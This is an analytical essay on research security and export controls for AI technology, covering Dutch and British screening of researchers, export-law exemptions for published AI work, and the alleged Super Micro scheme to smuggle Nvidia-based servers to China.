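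Britta Glennon, an economist, and colleagues used CVs and publication records to compare ethnically Chinese researchers with others. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 per cent less likely to attend an American doctoral programme, and those who attended became 4 per cent less likely to stay afterwards. Many went to other English-speaking countries instead. This design is stronger than a one-off survey because it has a comparison group, but the period began before the initiative and included a trade war and stricter visa checks. The studies support the claim that the United States lost talent because of political tension. They do not show how much of that loss prosecutors caused, or how many people prosecutions deterred from passing on secrets.

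### The Dutch start with advice

In January 2022 the Dutch government and universities published national guidelines on knowledge security, the Dutch term for keeping sensitive research out of the wrong hands. The government also opened a National Contact Point for Knowledge Security. A university unsure about a foreign partner can ask the contact point instead of working out which official to call. Several ministries and the intelligence services then combine what they know into a single answer.

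The contact point gave just over 640 pieces of advice in four years, or about three a week for the whole country, according to Rijksoverheid's *Aanpak Kennisveiligheid* (2026), a progress letter to parliament from education minister Rianne Letschert. An evaluation found the service effective, but universities wanted more help with complicated cases and better sources on researchers' affiliations. Letschert has decided that the contact point should also warn institutions without being asked, which would help universities that see nothing wrong with a partner.

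Universities have acted on such advice. According to the broadcaster NOS, cited in the same letter, hundreds of collaborations and job applications fell through on the recommendation of the institutions' own knowledge-security teams. This is a better measure of the advice's effect than a count of meetings, but it does not show how many of the rejected partners and applicants were dangerous. Some institutions told the government that the policy restricted academic freedom, while a growing number also saw it as protection against covert influence.

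The Netherlands also backs its advice with some legal measures. Since 2019 a government task force has supervised how universities comply with sanctions provisions that forbid transferring certain knowledge to Iran, North Korea, Russia and Belarus. Since May 2025 leaking sensitive information on behalf of a foreign government can be a crime even if the information is not a state secret, provided the leak could seriously harm Dutch interests.

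### The Dutch screening bill

Robbert Dijkgraaf, then the Dutch education minister, announced in 2022 that the government would screen people before they could work with sensitive technology. The resulting bill, Rijksoverheid's *Wet screening kennisveiligheid*, covers researchers, students and technical support staff. Its fields include AI, nuclear technology, quantum technology, biotechnology and microchips, according to Security Management's *Screening voor wetenschappers die met sensitieve kennis willen werken*. It applies to universities, colleges of applied science and research institutes such as TNO. Each institution would have had to identify where it used the listed technologies and restrict access to them.

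The government expected about 8,000 screenings a year when it published the bill for consultation in April 2025, according to Computable, a Dutch technology magazine. Justis, the justice ministry's screening authority, would have carried them out. Punt's *Opnieuw uitstel screening van wetenschappers in gevoelige vakgebieden* (2026) reports that the plan would have affected master's students as well as about 40 per cent of researchers taking jobs in science and technology.

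The universities called this version of screening unworkable, though they did not reject screening in principle. They expected long waits that would send good applicants to other countries. Caspar van den Berg, who chairs the universities' association UNL, also doubted that the law would make the country safer. The Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of parliament, published questions about a newspaper report that the law would cost universities tens of millions of euros. KNAW, the national academy of sciences, had warned since 2023 that such a law might be disproportionate and hard to carry out.

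Letschert largely agreed. In June 2026 she told parliament that broad screening was not feasible, and her letter, Rijksoverheid's *Stand van zaken screening kennisveiligheid* (2026), explains why. The bill did not define sensitive work sharply enough, so institutions might have screened far more people than necessary. They would also have had to announce publicly which departments fell under the law, giving foreign services a list of targets. Letschert therefore wanted the government to choose the departments, but the experts who could do this were scarce and scattered across many organisations.

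The coalition had wanted to screen only researchers and doctoral students from outside the European Union. The government had already concluded that it could not legally limit screening to them, so Dutch and other European applicants would have had to undergo it too. Screening only university staff also achieves little in a joint project with a chip maker, because the company's staff see the same technology. Punt reports that the cabinet has decided against such screening for businesses.

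On 30 October 2026 Letschert sent parliament an update, Rijksoverheid's *Stand van zaken haalbaarheidsanalyse screening kennisveiligheid* (2026), on her study of whether a narrower version of screening is feasible. She wants a shorter list of technologies and may exempt students, according to Vox's *Plannen kennisveiligheid* (2026). She hopes to give parliament her conclusion in the spring of 2027. KNAW and the research funder NWO welcomed the narrower plan but still see a risk of discrimination and a threat to academic freedom. As of late 2026, the Dutch advice service is well used, but the country has no screening law.

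The plan may have had some effect anyway. When Punt asked Letschert whether the threat of screening had made universities more aware of the risks, she said she thought so, because it showed them that they had to take the subject seriously. An investigation similarly changed Leybold, although it produced no conviction. But the effect on universities is only the minister's impression, and the intelligence services were also warning them during the same period.

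### Eight real risks among 8,000 applicants

Even if the government could screen everyone on time, most of the people it flagged would probably be harmless, because few applicants intend to pass on sensitive knowledge. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 8 of 8,000 applicants are a real risk, and that screening catches 80 per cent of them but wrongly flags 2 per cent of everyone else. It would catch about 6 of the 8 and wrongly flag about 160 others, so only about 4 per cent of the flagged applicants would be a real risk.

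Narrower screening improves these odds if officials choose the right departments. In the table, the error rates stay the same and only the group being screened changes.

| Illustration | People screened | Real risks among them | Caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad screening | 8,000 | 8 | about 6 | about 160 | about 4% |
| Narrow screening, all real risks included | 1,000 | 8 | about 6 | about 20 | about 24% |
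| Narrow screening, half the real risks missed | 1,000 | 4 | about 3 | about 20 | about 14% |

Whether 160 false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens to flagged applicants. Most governments would accept a week's delay while a specialist reads an applicant's papers. Automatic refusal, however, would turn away about 25 harmless researchers for each real risk it stopped. Specialist review is therefore essential, but it needs the technical expertise that Letschert says the government cannot yet organise.

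The example also leaves out deterrence, since some people may not apply if they expect a check, and it assumes that applicants tell the truth about their careers. Huismans, Warnier and colleagues (2026) used literature and case studies to examine identity and document fraud in the Netherlands, Australia, Germany and Sweden in *Identiteits- en documentfraude in de context van kennisveiligheid*, a RAND Europe report for the Dutch government. They found applicants who left defence-related institutions off their CVs or left an affiliation untranslated to make it harder to recognise. Others bought fake degrees or forged invitation letters for visas.

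No one knows how common this is, because the four countries mostly leave checks to individual institutions and none has a central reporting system. The people most likely to hide a military employer are also the most important to detect, so the true detection rate could be well below 80 per cent. RAND Europe recommends repeating checks at different stages and sharing more information between institutions and government.

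This finding weakens the case for one of Letschert's alternatives, requiring universities to control access themselves without government screening. Bergshoeff (2026) reports in *Kennisveiligheid* that the researchers warned against leaving the task entirely to institutions, which would struggle to detect fraud when a foreign government helps with it. A university can ask for a fuller CV, but usually only an intelligence service can check for information that a foreign military institute wants to hide.

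### British advice and vetting

Britain runs both an advice service and a compulsory vetting scheme. The government set up the advice service, the Research Collaboration Advice Team, in 2021. It has 19 staff, including 13 advisers in five cities. The team has worked with more than 155 institutions since March 2022, through over 3,800 contacts and 500 cases, according to the UK government's *Research Collaboration Advice Team* (2026). AI is among the topics it advises on most. University staff raised most of the cases that needed tailored advice, so institutions evidently trust the team enough to ask for help. In a 2025 survey, institutions rated their own policies as more mature than in 2023, but nobody checked these ratings independently.

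Under the vetting scheme, the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS), certain foreign students and researchers need a certificate before they can study or work in sensitive fields (FCDO, the Foreign Office, *Academic Technology Approval Scheme* guidance). The duty applies to employers only if they also hold a licence to sponsor students. A university therefore has to wait for a researcher's certificate, but a company without that licence could hire the same person for similar work with no certificate. Much the same gap between universities and companies troubled the Dutch.

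In a January 2026 parliamentary debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026), the minister Seema Malhotra said applications had risen from about 17,000 in 2017 to about 35,000 in the past year. In Times Higher Education's *‘Serious failings’ in UK security checks on researchers*, a Foreign Office spokesperson put the figure at nearly 40,000 a year and said officials had rejected about 3 per cent of applications in 2024. At that rate, officials would refuse around a thousand applications a year.

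It is hard to judge the accuracy of the screening from these figures. The government doesn't say how many of the people it refused were real risks, and it told a member of Parliament, in an answer on Parallel Parliament, that it withholds the breakdown of applications by country on national security grounds. Publishing the number of refusals by field and broad reason, after a delay, would be as useful here as publishing the number of blocked purchases would be in the Netherlands.

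Officials received 33,945 applications under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) between 1 January and 13 November 2025, and 670 of them, or about 2 per cent, took longer than the target of 30 working days (Parallel Parliament, *Academic Technology Approval Scheme*, 2025). The final share could be higher, because applications from the last six weeks could not yet have missed the target. Wendy Chamberlain, the member of Parliament for North East Fife, said that some academics and students at St Andrews had waited up to six months and that large companies had pulled out of university projects elsewhere because they could not wait. When her office rang the Foreign Office about one case, the person who answered did not know what ATAS was.

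### What export law does not cover in an AI group

A doctoral student might train a model to pick out vehicles in satellite images, present a paper on it at a conference, and put the code online with the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. An engineer at a missile institute abroad could then download everything. Publishing work this way has generally not required an export licence.

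American export rules do not cover technology and software that their owners have published for anyone to obtain and pass on. They also exclude fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and have not agreed to keep secret for commercial or national security reasons. This policy dates from a 1985 presidential directive, which held that the government should classify such research if it wants to restrict it. European export rules have similar exemptions for basic scientific research and information in the public domain.

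These exemptions exist partly for practical reasons. No agency could review every machine-learning paper before publication, and governments cannot use licensing to retrieve a file that thousands of people have copied. The exemptions also carry a security risk, because a published method may help a weapons laboratory as much as a hospital. Governments accept this risk because publication lets other scientists, including their own, check the work and build on it.

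The exemptions do not cover hardware, so a university still needs any required licence to ship an AI server abroad. They also do not cover confidential material that a partner has supplied. If a chip maker lends the group controlled design files, those files remain controlled even if the group plans to publish its own results, and showing them to a foreign student may be a deemed export.

Export law can reach unpublished code and weights, but ordinary training code usually falls into the least restricted class, which a group needs a licence to export only for certain destinations, recipients or uses. In January 2025 BIS issued a rule that would have controlled the unpublished weights of the very largest models, but in May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the rule. Few academic groups could have afforded to train a model large enough to fall under it.

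A university has more control over its unpublished work, user accounts and computing than export law does. It can keep unpublished weights in a restricted folder, close a visitor's account on the day the visit ends, and refuse remote accounts to people whose employers it cannot identify. It can also monitor how much of its computing cluster each project uses, since a guest could run jobs unrelated to the agreed research. Its contracts can name the people who will take part, require them to disclose every employer and funder, and forbid them to pass the work to military partners. If someone breaks the contract, the university cannot recover files already copied, but it has a reason to end the collaboration before more are taken.

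### Joint work with military-linked institutions

The best documented risk comes from collaboration, and the clearest concern is the "Seven Sons of National Defence", Chinese universities that work closely with the army. According to findings by the investigative outlet Follow the Money, summarised by Bergshoeff, more than half of their budget goes to research with military uses. Punt mentions an earlier case, revealed by Delft University of Technology's campus newspaper, in which the university unintentionally helped the Chinese army.

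Two American investigations in 2025 tried to measure such ties through publications. In one, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party searched for papers from June 2023 to June 2025 that acknowledged Pentagon funding and had co-authors at Chinese institutions. It found about 1,400, more than half of which involved organisations linked to China's defence research and industry. The search covered all fields, so it does not give a separate figure for AI.

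Strider Technologies, a company that sells security intelligence, and the Human Rights Foundation published a report on AI research at two Chinese state-backed laboratories, Zhejiang Lab and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute. They traced the laboratories' ties to the defence electronics group CETC and to state surveillance, and counted roughly 3,000 papers that the laboratories' researchers had written since 2020 with foreign colleagues, including some at leading Western universities.

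Counting joint papers is a method anyone can repeat. But a joint paper shows that people worked together, not that one of them diverted anything, and armies that took no part can also read the published result. The concern is what colleagues share during the work, such as unpublished data, failed experiments and practical advice on making a model work, which bibliographic searches don't capture. The searches also miss researchers who conceal a military affiliation, and they include civilian scientists who work at large universities with defence contracts.

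Diversion through academic computing clusters is a plausible risk, but there is less evidence about it and its size is unknown. Neither investigation measured how often foreign partners use university accounts to train models for unauthorised purposes. Universities could find out more by using their own records to compare the jobs that visitors ran with the projects they came to work on.

### Knowledge and talent

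Those who want tighter limits point out that knowledge cannot be taken back. Malhotra made this argument for ATAS, and the AIVD warns that China deliberately sends students and scientists abroad to acquire technology. A visiting researcher may take home enough skill to train others, and over a few years this could help a foreign military laboratory more than a shipment of equipment would. If the host country later faces that laboratory's products in a war, the loss would far exceed the value of one doctoral thesis.

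Defenders of openness reply that the country also loses the people it turns away, which matters especially in AI. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers with papers at the 2022 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It found that among top researchers at American institutions, slightly more did their first degree in China than in the United States. Some of those educated in China would otherwise have strengthened Chinese laboratories. A rule that drives away many such researchers to stop a few transfers could leave the country behind in AI.

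Both arguments are sound, and which carries more weight depends on the project. A group that publishes everything and uses public data has little to gain from screening its students. A group that holds a chip maker's confidential designs or a military sponsor's data has much more to lose, and can check the few people who need access. This is a reason to control particular projects rather than whole fields or nationalities. Such controls would have spared many of the scientists whom the China Initiative frightened, and would reduce false alarms.

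Some universities restrict partner institutions rather than individuals. Eindhoven University of Technology and Maastricht University recently cut ties with all of the Seven Sons. Other Dutch universities say they see the risks and are proceeding carefully, but do not want a ban for now. Cutting ties requires few resources and no intelligence on individuals. However, it does not stop a researcher from leaving one of the Seven Sons off a CV, and it may end harmless projects along with risky ones.

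Judgements like these are harder when money is involved, as at Leiden University. Bergshoeff, citing the newspaper NRC, reports that the university wants Chinese students from Xi'an Jiaotong University to spend a year on its mathematics degree. Lecturers are worried because students sometimes work with sensitive data and Xi'an Jiaotong reportedly has close ties to the army. The dean wants to extend the plan to other subjects, and the students could bring in millions of euros a year. The first 200 might arrive in 2029, and a Dutch screening law would not cover them if Letschert exempts students.

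## Smuggled AI servers and the Super Micro case

A company that sells AI servers loses control over who uses them once they ship, unlike a university, which can decide who joins a project and who gets an account on its computers. Nvidia, a California company, designs many of the graphics processing units (GPUs) in these servers, the chips that train and run most large AI models. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful GPUs to China.

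Nvidia sells many of its GPUs through manufacturers that build them into servers. One of them, Super Micro Computer of San Jose, accounts for about 9 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, according to Business Standard's *US charges Super Micro co-founder with smuggling AI chips to China*. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged a Super Micro co-founder and two associates with conspiring to send the company's servers to China. It was the biggest chip-smuggling case they had brought since the restrictions began.

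### The alleged route

Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Super Micro, sat on its board and ran business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, gives the prosecutors' account.

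Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, and from there they went to the buyer. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes for China. Nobody involved had a licence to send them there.

The buyer ordered about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Many press reports, including *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* (Scannell, 2026), treat that whole sum as smuggled. Prosecutors say that "massive quantities" reached China, but they give a figure only for the servers diverted between late April and mid-May 2025, which were worth at least $510 million.

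Those weeks came just before a deadline. The outgoing Biden administration had announced in January 2025 that AI chips would need a licence for Southeast Asia from mid-May. That month, according to Business Standard, Liaw allegedly wrote to an executive at the buyer, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" The Trump administration scrapped the rule, so exporters could keep shipping such servers to Thailand, Malaysia or Singapore without a licence. No licensing officer had to examine the buyer before a shipment left, and Super Micro's own compliance team decided whether to ship.

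The indictment identifies the buyer only as "Company-1". Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) identified it as OBON, a Bangkok company, citing unnamed people. They also said the Chinese technology group Alibaba was one of several final customers. OBON had created Siam AI, which Thailand promotes as its national cloud provider, according to The Star's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026). Alibaba denied any involvement and said it had never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres. Quartz (2026) reported at the time that US authorities had not publicly accused either company of wrongdoing.

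### The audit and the inspection

As the buyer's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), an analysis of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly had the holds removed. Prosecutors also accuse Chang of arranging a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that made it appear the buyer had enough data-centre space for its orders.

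In August 2025 the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in storage, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors say the auditors were looking at dummies, non-working copies of servers that had already gone to China. One auditor was away at entertainment the buyer had paid for, and allegedly relied on photographs and videos Sun had taken.

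The US Commerce Department arranged its own inspection that December. According to the indictment, on 18 December a surveillance camera recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto dummy servers and boxes. Sun then allegedly posed as an assistant from the buyer's law firm and answered the inspectors' questions. Prosecutors obtained the indictment three months later.

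Super Micro says it was a victim of deception, and prosecutors have not charged it. Its independent directors opened an investigation with outside lawyers. In August 2026 the company said its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme. Singapore's home affairs ministry, which is investigating possible false declarations about server purchases, said in November that Super Micro had given it only limited cooperation. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* reports that the company disputes this.

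The board had earlier reasons to supervise compliance closely. Fortune (2026) reports that Super Micro had violated export controls before. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* recounts that the company paid $17.5 million in 2020 to settle with the US securities regulator over its accounts. Liaw left the company during that period, returned as a consultant in 2021 and rejoined the board in 2023. In 2024, a short-seller accused Super Micro of breaking export controls. A special committee then found no evidence of fraud, and accounting problems are in any case poor evidence of smuggling.

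If the allegations are true, a Super Micro director with responsibility for sales could get a hold on an order lifted, whereas at Leybold, the vacuum-equipment maker, nothing could ship without the export office's signature. More training for compliance staff would not fix this weakness. The compliance team had noticed the problem, but its warning went to people who had a reason to suppress it. The alleged scheme would have been harder to continue if only independent directors could lift a hold on an order of this size.

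### What Sun admitted

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four conspiracy counts, covering export-control violations, smuggling, defrauding the United States and obstruction of justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The March indictment had contained all but the obstruction count. EconoTimes, a minor outlet, dates the plea agreement to 12 November, but the press had reported the plea a month earlier.

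The agreement requires Sun to give information and testify if prosecutors ask. He is under home detention in New York, two of his bank accounts are frozen, and the court will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang lives in Taiwan and has not appeared in court, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*.

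Sun admitted his own part in the four conspiracies by pleading guilty. His plea does not establish who else took part or whether every detail in the indictment is right, and prosecutors still have to prove their case against Liaw. Sun could be an important witness because he allegedly helped to stage the dummies. Liaw's lawyers could argue that Sun has an interest in pleasing the prosecution because he is awaiting sentence.

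### A hundred megawatts

AI servers use a lot of electricity, so a buyer cannot easily hide that it lacks the power to run them. US officials told Bloomberg that Nvidia should have noticed that OBON lacked the roughly 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity its orders required, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. Thailand's operating AI data centres totalled only a few hundred megawatts, so a new site of that size would have been major local news.

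The officials' figure is plausible. If a server with eight GPUs costs about $350,000 and draws 10 to 14 kilowatts, an order of $2.5 billion would buy about 7,100 servers, which would need 70 to 100 megawatts before cooling. A sales manager could do this calculation in a few minutes from the company's price list and specifications.

Nvidia rejected the criticism. A spokesperson called a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country "an opportunity for America, not a 'red flag' to be feared", and said that servers help young companies raise money and secure data-centre space. This argument has some merit. A company may order servers before its building is ready, because delivery can take months and lenders accept the hardware as security. If sellers refused every customer without a finished data centre, they would turn away many honest ones.

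But a red flag only obliges the seller to ask questions, and the obvious questions here were which building would house the servers and when it would have power. Nvidia's answer is also more convincing for a first order than for servers that have sat in a warehouse for months while the customer orders more. Super Micro's compliance team apparently asked about space, since the defendants allegedly forged leases. Checking with the landlord or the electricity company would have been more reliable than accepting the buyer's documents.

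BIS made much the same point in its May 2025 guidance on the diversion of advanced chips. It told sellers to be wary of customers that began buying such chips only after the 2022 controls, and of data centres that could not confirm they had the power, cooling and space to run the equipment. Most of the $510 million of servers had probably already shipped by then, but the guidance came three months before the August audit, so by the time of the audit a seller could hardly claim not to know that missing power capacity was a warning sign.

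Nvidia was further from the buyer than Super Micro was. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators in December 2026 that the smuggling happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). That distance matters less when a country's total orders look too large. Daniel Remler, a former head of AI policy at the State Department, said he had never got a straight answer about how Southeast Asia could absorb so many chips without serving customers in China. Nvidia could compare its shipments to the region with the data-centre capacity there, even without knowing about any particular forged lease.

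*Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), from the think tank FDD, uses the case to argue that industry cannot police itself. That goes a little too far, because Super Micro's own staff raised the alarm before any Commerce inspector visited the warehouse. But the company apparently didn't have to tell anyone outside it. If it had been required to report the holds to BIS, BIS could have sent it an "is informed" letter requiring a licence for this one buyer.

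### Other cases, and who counts them

The next major defendant was Greg Lui, the owner of a technology company in California's San Gabriel Valley. Federal agents arrested him on 1 October 2026 on three counts, and prosecutors accuse him of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China (Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026)). No court has yet tested the accusations.

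According to EconoTimes, Taiwanese prosecutors in the port city of Keelung indicted nine people on 24 August and alleged that 74 of 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips had entered China. If the allegation is right, smugglers were still moving some of Nvidia's newest hardware after the Super Micro charges.

The smaller American cases involved simpler disguises. In Tampa, prosecutors allege that a company called Janford Realtor bought GPUs bound for China, although it had never completed a property deal. In Houston, they allege that workers at a warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with labels for a brand that does not exist. A Los Angeles case concerns shipments whose paperwork listed Malaysia or Singapore as the destination, where exports needed no licence at the time. MCAC's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* (2026) describes a case against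 Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English, whom prosecutors accuse of trying to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips and ship them to China through Thailand.

A seller could have seen through some of these disguises with a few minutes' research, for example by finding that a property company buying AI chips had never sold a property. The Los Angeles shipments would have been harder to spot, because the declared route was lawful and the papers looked valid when the goods left the country.

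Published counts of defendants differ. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that the Commerce and Justice departments, in a joint statement on 17 November 2026, counted 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration. Two weeks later, EconoTimes counted 14 defendants in five prosecutions. EconoTimes may have left out Zheng, Kelly and English, which would explain the difference of one case and three people, but only the matching numbers support this. Neither total appears to include the nine people in Taiwan. Neither includes anyone from Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation, because prosecutors have not charged anyone there.

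According to the same joint statement, export-control penalties had risen 18-fold since the Biden administration. Like the rise in BIS penalties in 2025, this increase is weak evidence of what smugglers are doing. For AI chips, a count of servers recovered before they reached China would be more useful. The American charges mostly concern hardware that had already gone.

### Estimates of what got through

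Nvidia's Jensen Huang conceded to the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were getting computers with the company's chips into China, according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. Two months earlier, Nvidia was arguing that Chinese buyers had no need to smuggle its hardware because Huawei's chips were improving.

The size of the trade is much less certain. The largest published figure in these reports comes from Bloomberg, which found that operators in western China were building dozens of data centres that could hold about 115,000 restricted Nvidia processors. Construction plans show only that operators hope to obtain chips, and developers may exaggerate to attract investors or local subsidies. Bloomberg's unnamed sources say US officials now believe that at least that many have been smuggled. The officials have not published how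 they reached this view, so the figure is best read as their guess at the minimum.

A Financial Times investigation, summarised by The Next Web, put the flow at about $1 billion of advanced processors in the three months after the US tightened its controls. That is a value over three months, whereas the officials' figure is a number of chips over several years. Multiplying it by four would give an unreliable annual total, because buyers may have stocked up just after the new restrictions and then slowed down.

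The two estimates can still be compared using the assumed price of $350,000 for a server with eight GPUs. At about $44,000 per chip, 115,000 chips would come to roughly $5 billion, and the Financial Times figure would be about 23,000 chips. If the officials are right, one quarter's smuggling was equal to a fifth of their estimated total. That is possible, but the total could also be well above $5 billion.

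These numbers are not a reliable guide to how often smugglers get caught. The $510 million of servers that prosecutors say went to China in the spring of 2025 would be 10 per cent of $5 billion, and the full $2.5 billion of orders would be half. But the officials probably drew on the Super Micro investigation when they made their estimate. They also call it a minimum, so the share that investigators have found could be far lower than either percentage.

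### Inspectors and their budget

BIS is small compared with the trade it supervises. Its requested increase for fiscal 2027 implies a fiscal 2026 budget of about $235 million. The Next Web reports that the 2026 budget was 23 per cent higher than the previous year's, which implies about $190 million in fiscal 2025. The orders in the Super Micro case alone were worth more than ten times BIS's annual budget, and BIS also has to deal with machine tools, aircraft parts, chemicals and exports to Russia.

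BIS's end-use checks in fiscal 2025 averaged 25 per country. If officers had spread them evenly, 25 checks would have had to cover every importer of controlled American goods in Thailand, including the buyer in Bangkok. Officers do favour riskier destinations, but a network can move its purchases to a new company or a neighbouring country faster than BIS can post more people abroad.

More money would help, and so would a better way of checking. If the allegations are right, the auditors of August 2025 counted boxes and stickers, and their total of 2,107 looked convincing. Officers could instead pick a few machines at random, open them and switch them on. If a warehouse held only dummies, checking one machine would expose it. Even if half the servers were genuine, the chance of picking ten genuine ones in a row would be about one in a thousand. Checking ten machines takes an afternoon, so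 officers could do it without a larger budget, though they would need a power supply and someone who knows what a working server looks like.

Officers could also learn more from sellers. A manufacturer knows how many servers it has delivered and which of them have had no requests for software updates or repairs since. If Super Micro had reported that thousands of machines in Thailand had never needed a technician, BIS would have had a reason to visit long before December. Such a report takes little effort and does not require accusing a customer.

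### When smuggling pays

A smuggler gains m from an order if nobody notices and loses F if he is caught, which has a chance p of happening. On average he makes (1 − p) × m − p × F, which is positive as long as p is below the break-even chance, m/(m + F). Enforcement deters a purely calculating smuggler only if his chance of being caught is higher than the break-even chance.

A smuggler who resold a $7.6 million order, or roughly twenty servers, in China at a markup of 50 per cent would gain $3.8 million, which is m. The markup is an assumption and probably varies by chip and by month. If the authorities seize the goods and collect a penalty of twice their value, he loses $7.6 million plus $15.2 million, so F is $22.8 million. The break-even chance of being caught is 3.8 divided by 26.6, or about 14 per cent. Smuggling is therefore profitable on average if officials catch fewer than one order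 in seven.

The break-even chance depends on the markup but not on the size of the order, since the gain and the loss both grow with the order. It falls to about 8 per cent at a 25 per cent markup and rises to 25 per cent at a 100 per cent markup. It also depends heavily on what officials can actually take from the smuggler, as the table shows for the same order and the 50 per cent markup.

| What happens if he is caught | Loss | Break-even chance |
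|---|---|---|
| Officials seize the goods and collect the penalty | $22.8 million | 14% |
| The goods have already arrived, but a court takes his profit and the penalty | $15.2 million | 20% |
| Officials seize the goods, but he is abroad and never pays the penalty | $7.6 million | 33% |
| Officials seize the goods, collect the penalty and imprison him, which he would pay $10 million to avoid | $32.8 million | 10% |

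The outcome is worse for the government than any of these if the goods have arrived and the smuggler lives somewhere that will not extradite him. He loses almost nothing and keeps his profit, so smuggling is profitable however likely he is to be caught, and a larger fine makes no difference. Officials can impose losses on him only by seizing goods before delivery, freezing his accounts or cutting off his access to suppliers.

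Prison matters most for people within reach of American courts. The export conspiracy charge against Liaw, Chang and Sun carries up to 20 years, and the two other charges carry up to five years each, though a judge decides the actual term and maximum sentences are rare. In the table, a term that the smuggler would pay $10 million to avoid lowers the break-even chance from 14 to 10 per cent. The same term would hardly change the calculation for a $510 million consignment, because $10 million is small beside the potential profit.

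A prison sentence has one advantage over a fine because a network cannot share it out as a business expense. Each member faces prison alone and may prefer to cooperate. Sun, for example, agreed to testify, which could give investigators names and routes that they would not have got by seizing one shipment.

Risk also accumulates over repeated orders. A network with a 5 per cent risk on each order has a 40 per cent chance of losing at least one of ten orders. If it loses only that order, smuggling is still very profitable. But if investigators can use the first discovery to prove the other nine, the network risks penalties on everything it has delivered. The 40 per cent chance is then well above the 20 per cent break-even point in the table's second row, so the network should expect to lose money. Investigators who trace past shipments may therefore deter more smuggling than those who only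 make more arrests.

Calculations like these treat smugglers as more calculating than they probably are. People who have got away with smuggling several times tend to underestimate the risk, and a broker with debts may take a risk that isn't worth it. The calculations are still useful for comparing policies. Losing its licence could cost a seller far more than any fine, and a rule that lets officials stop goods before they leave protects the technology as well as punishing the smuggler.

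Washington can also reduce the markup by allowing legal sales. In December 2025 the White House said it would permit sales of certain chips to approved Chinese customers, and a month later BIS began to review applications for some older hardware case by case. A Chinese buyer who can get a chip legally has less reason to pay a smuggler for it. But legal sales give China the computing power that the controls were meant to deny it, and they don't reduce the markup on the newest chips.

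### Checking a chip's location

All of these methods depend on people noticing something. A location check would let the seller or the government check a chip's location using the chip itself. The manufacturer would put a secret cryptographic key in each chip. A trusted computer at a known place near the declared data centre would send the chip a random number. The chip would sign the number with its key and send it back, and the trusted computer would measure how long the reply took.

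The method works because no signal travels faster than light. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so each millisecond of a round trip allows for at most 100 kilometres between the two machines. If a chip responds to a computer in Bangkok within 5 milliseconds, it is at most about 500 kilometres away. The nearest part of China is roughly 800 kilometres from Bangkok, so the chip cannot be in China. A chip in Shanghai would need nearly 30 milliseconds to respond, even over a perfect connection.

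A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its replies, but can make it seem closer only by extracting the key or finding a faster route. This makes the check hard to cheat with paperwork and stickers. A dummy server has no key, so it could not reply at all. If Super Micro's auditors had been able to run this test in August 2025, 2,107 machines would not have replied.

A chip's failure to respond would not prove smuggling, however, because the server might still be in its crate. The buyer could also say that its data centre was not ready, and some honest customers keep sensitive machines off the internet. A rule would need to set a deadline for each chip's first response and have an official or auditor visit any chip that missed it. Slow responses can also raise false alarms, because a congested network can make a chip in Bangkok look as if it might be in China. Using several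 trusted computers and repeating the tests would reduce these errors.

Chips that smugglers have already delivered may lack the key needed for a location check, and a government laboratory with enough time might extract the key from a new chip. Customers may distrust a function that regularly contacts an American company, even if it reports only location. A location check also does not identify the user, so a chip that has never left Malaysia would pass even while a Chinese company rented it over the internet.

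Nvidia has started to move in this direction. Huang told the Senate committee that a technology called Fleet Intelligence would help detect and prevent diversion, according to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*. Nvidia has also created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence. A tool the seller controls could work well if the seller wants to find diversion. The Super Micro allegations are a reason to send the tool's alerts to someone outside the sales department, and preferably to BIS as well.

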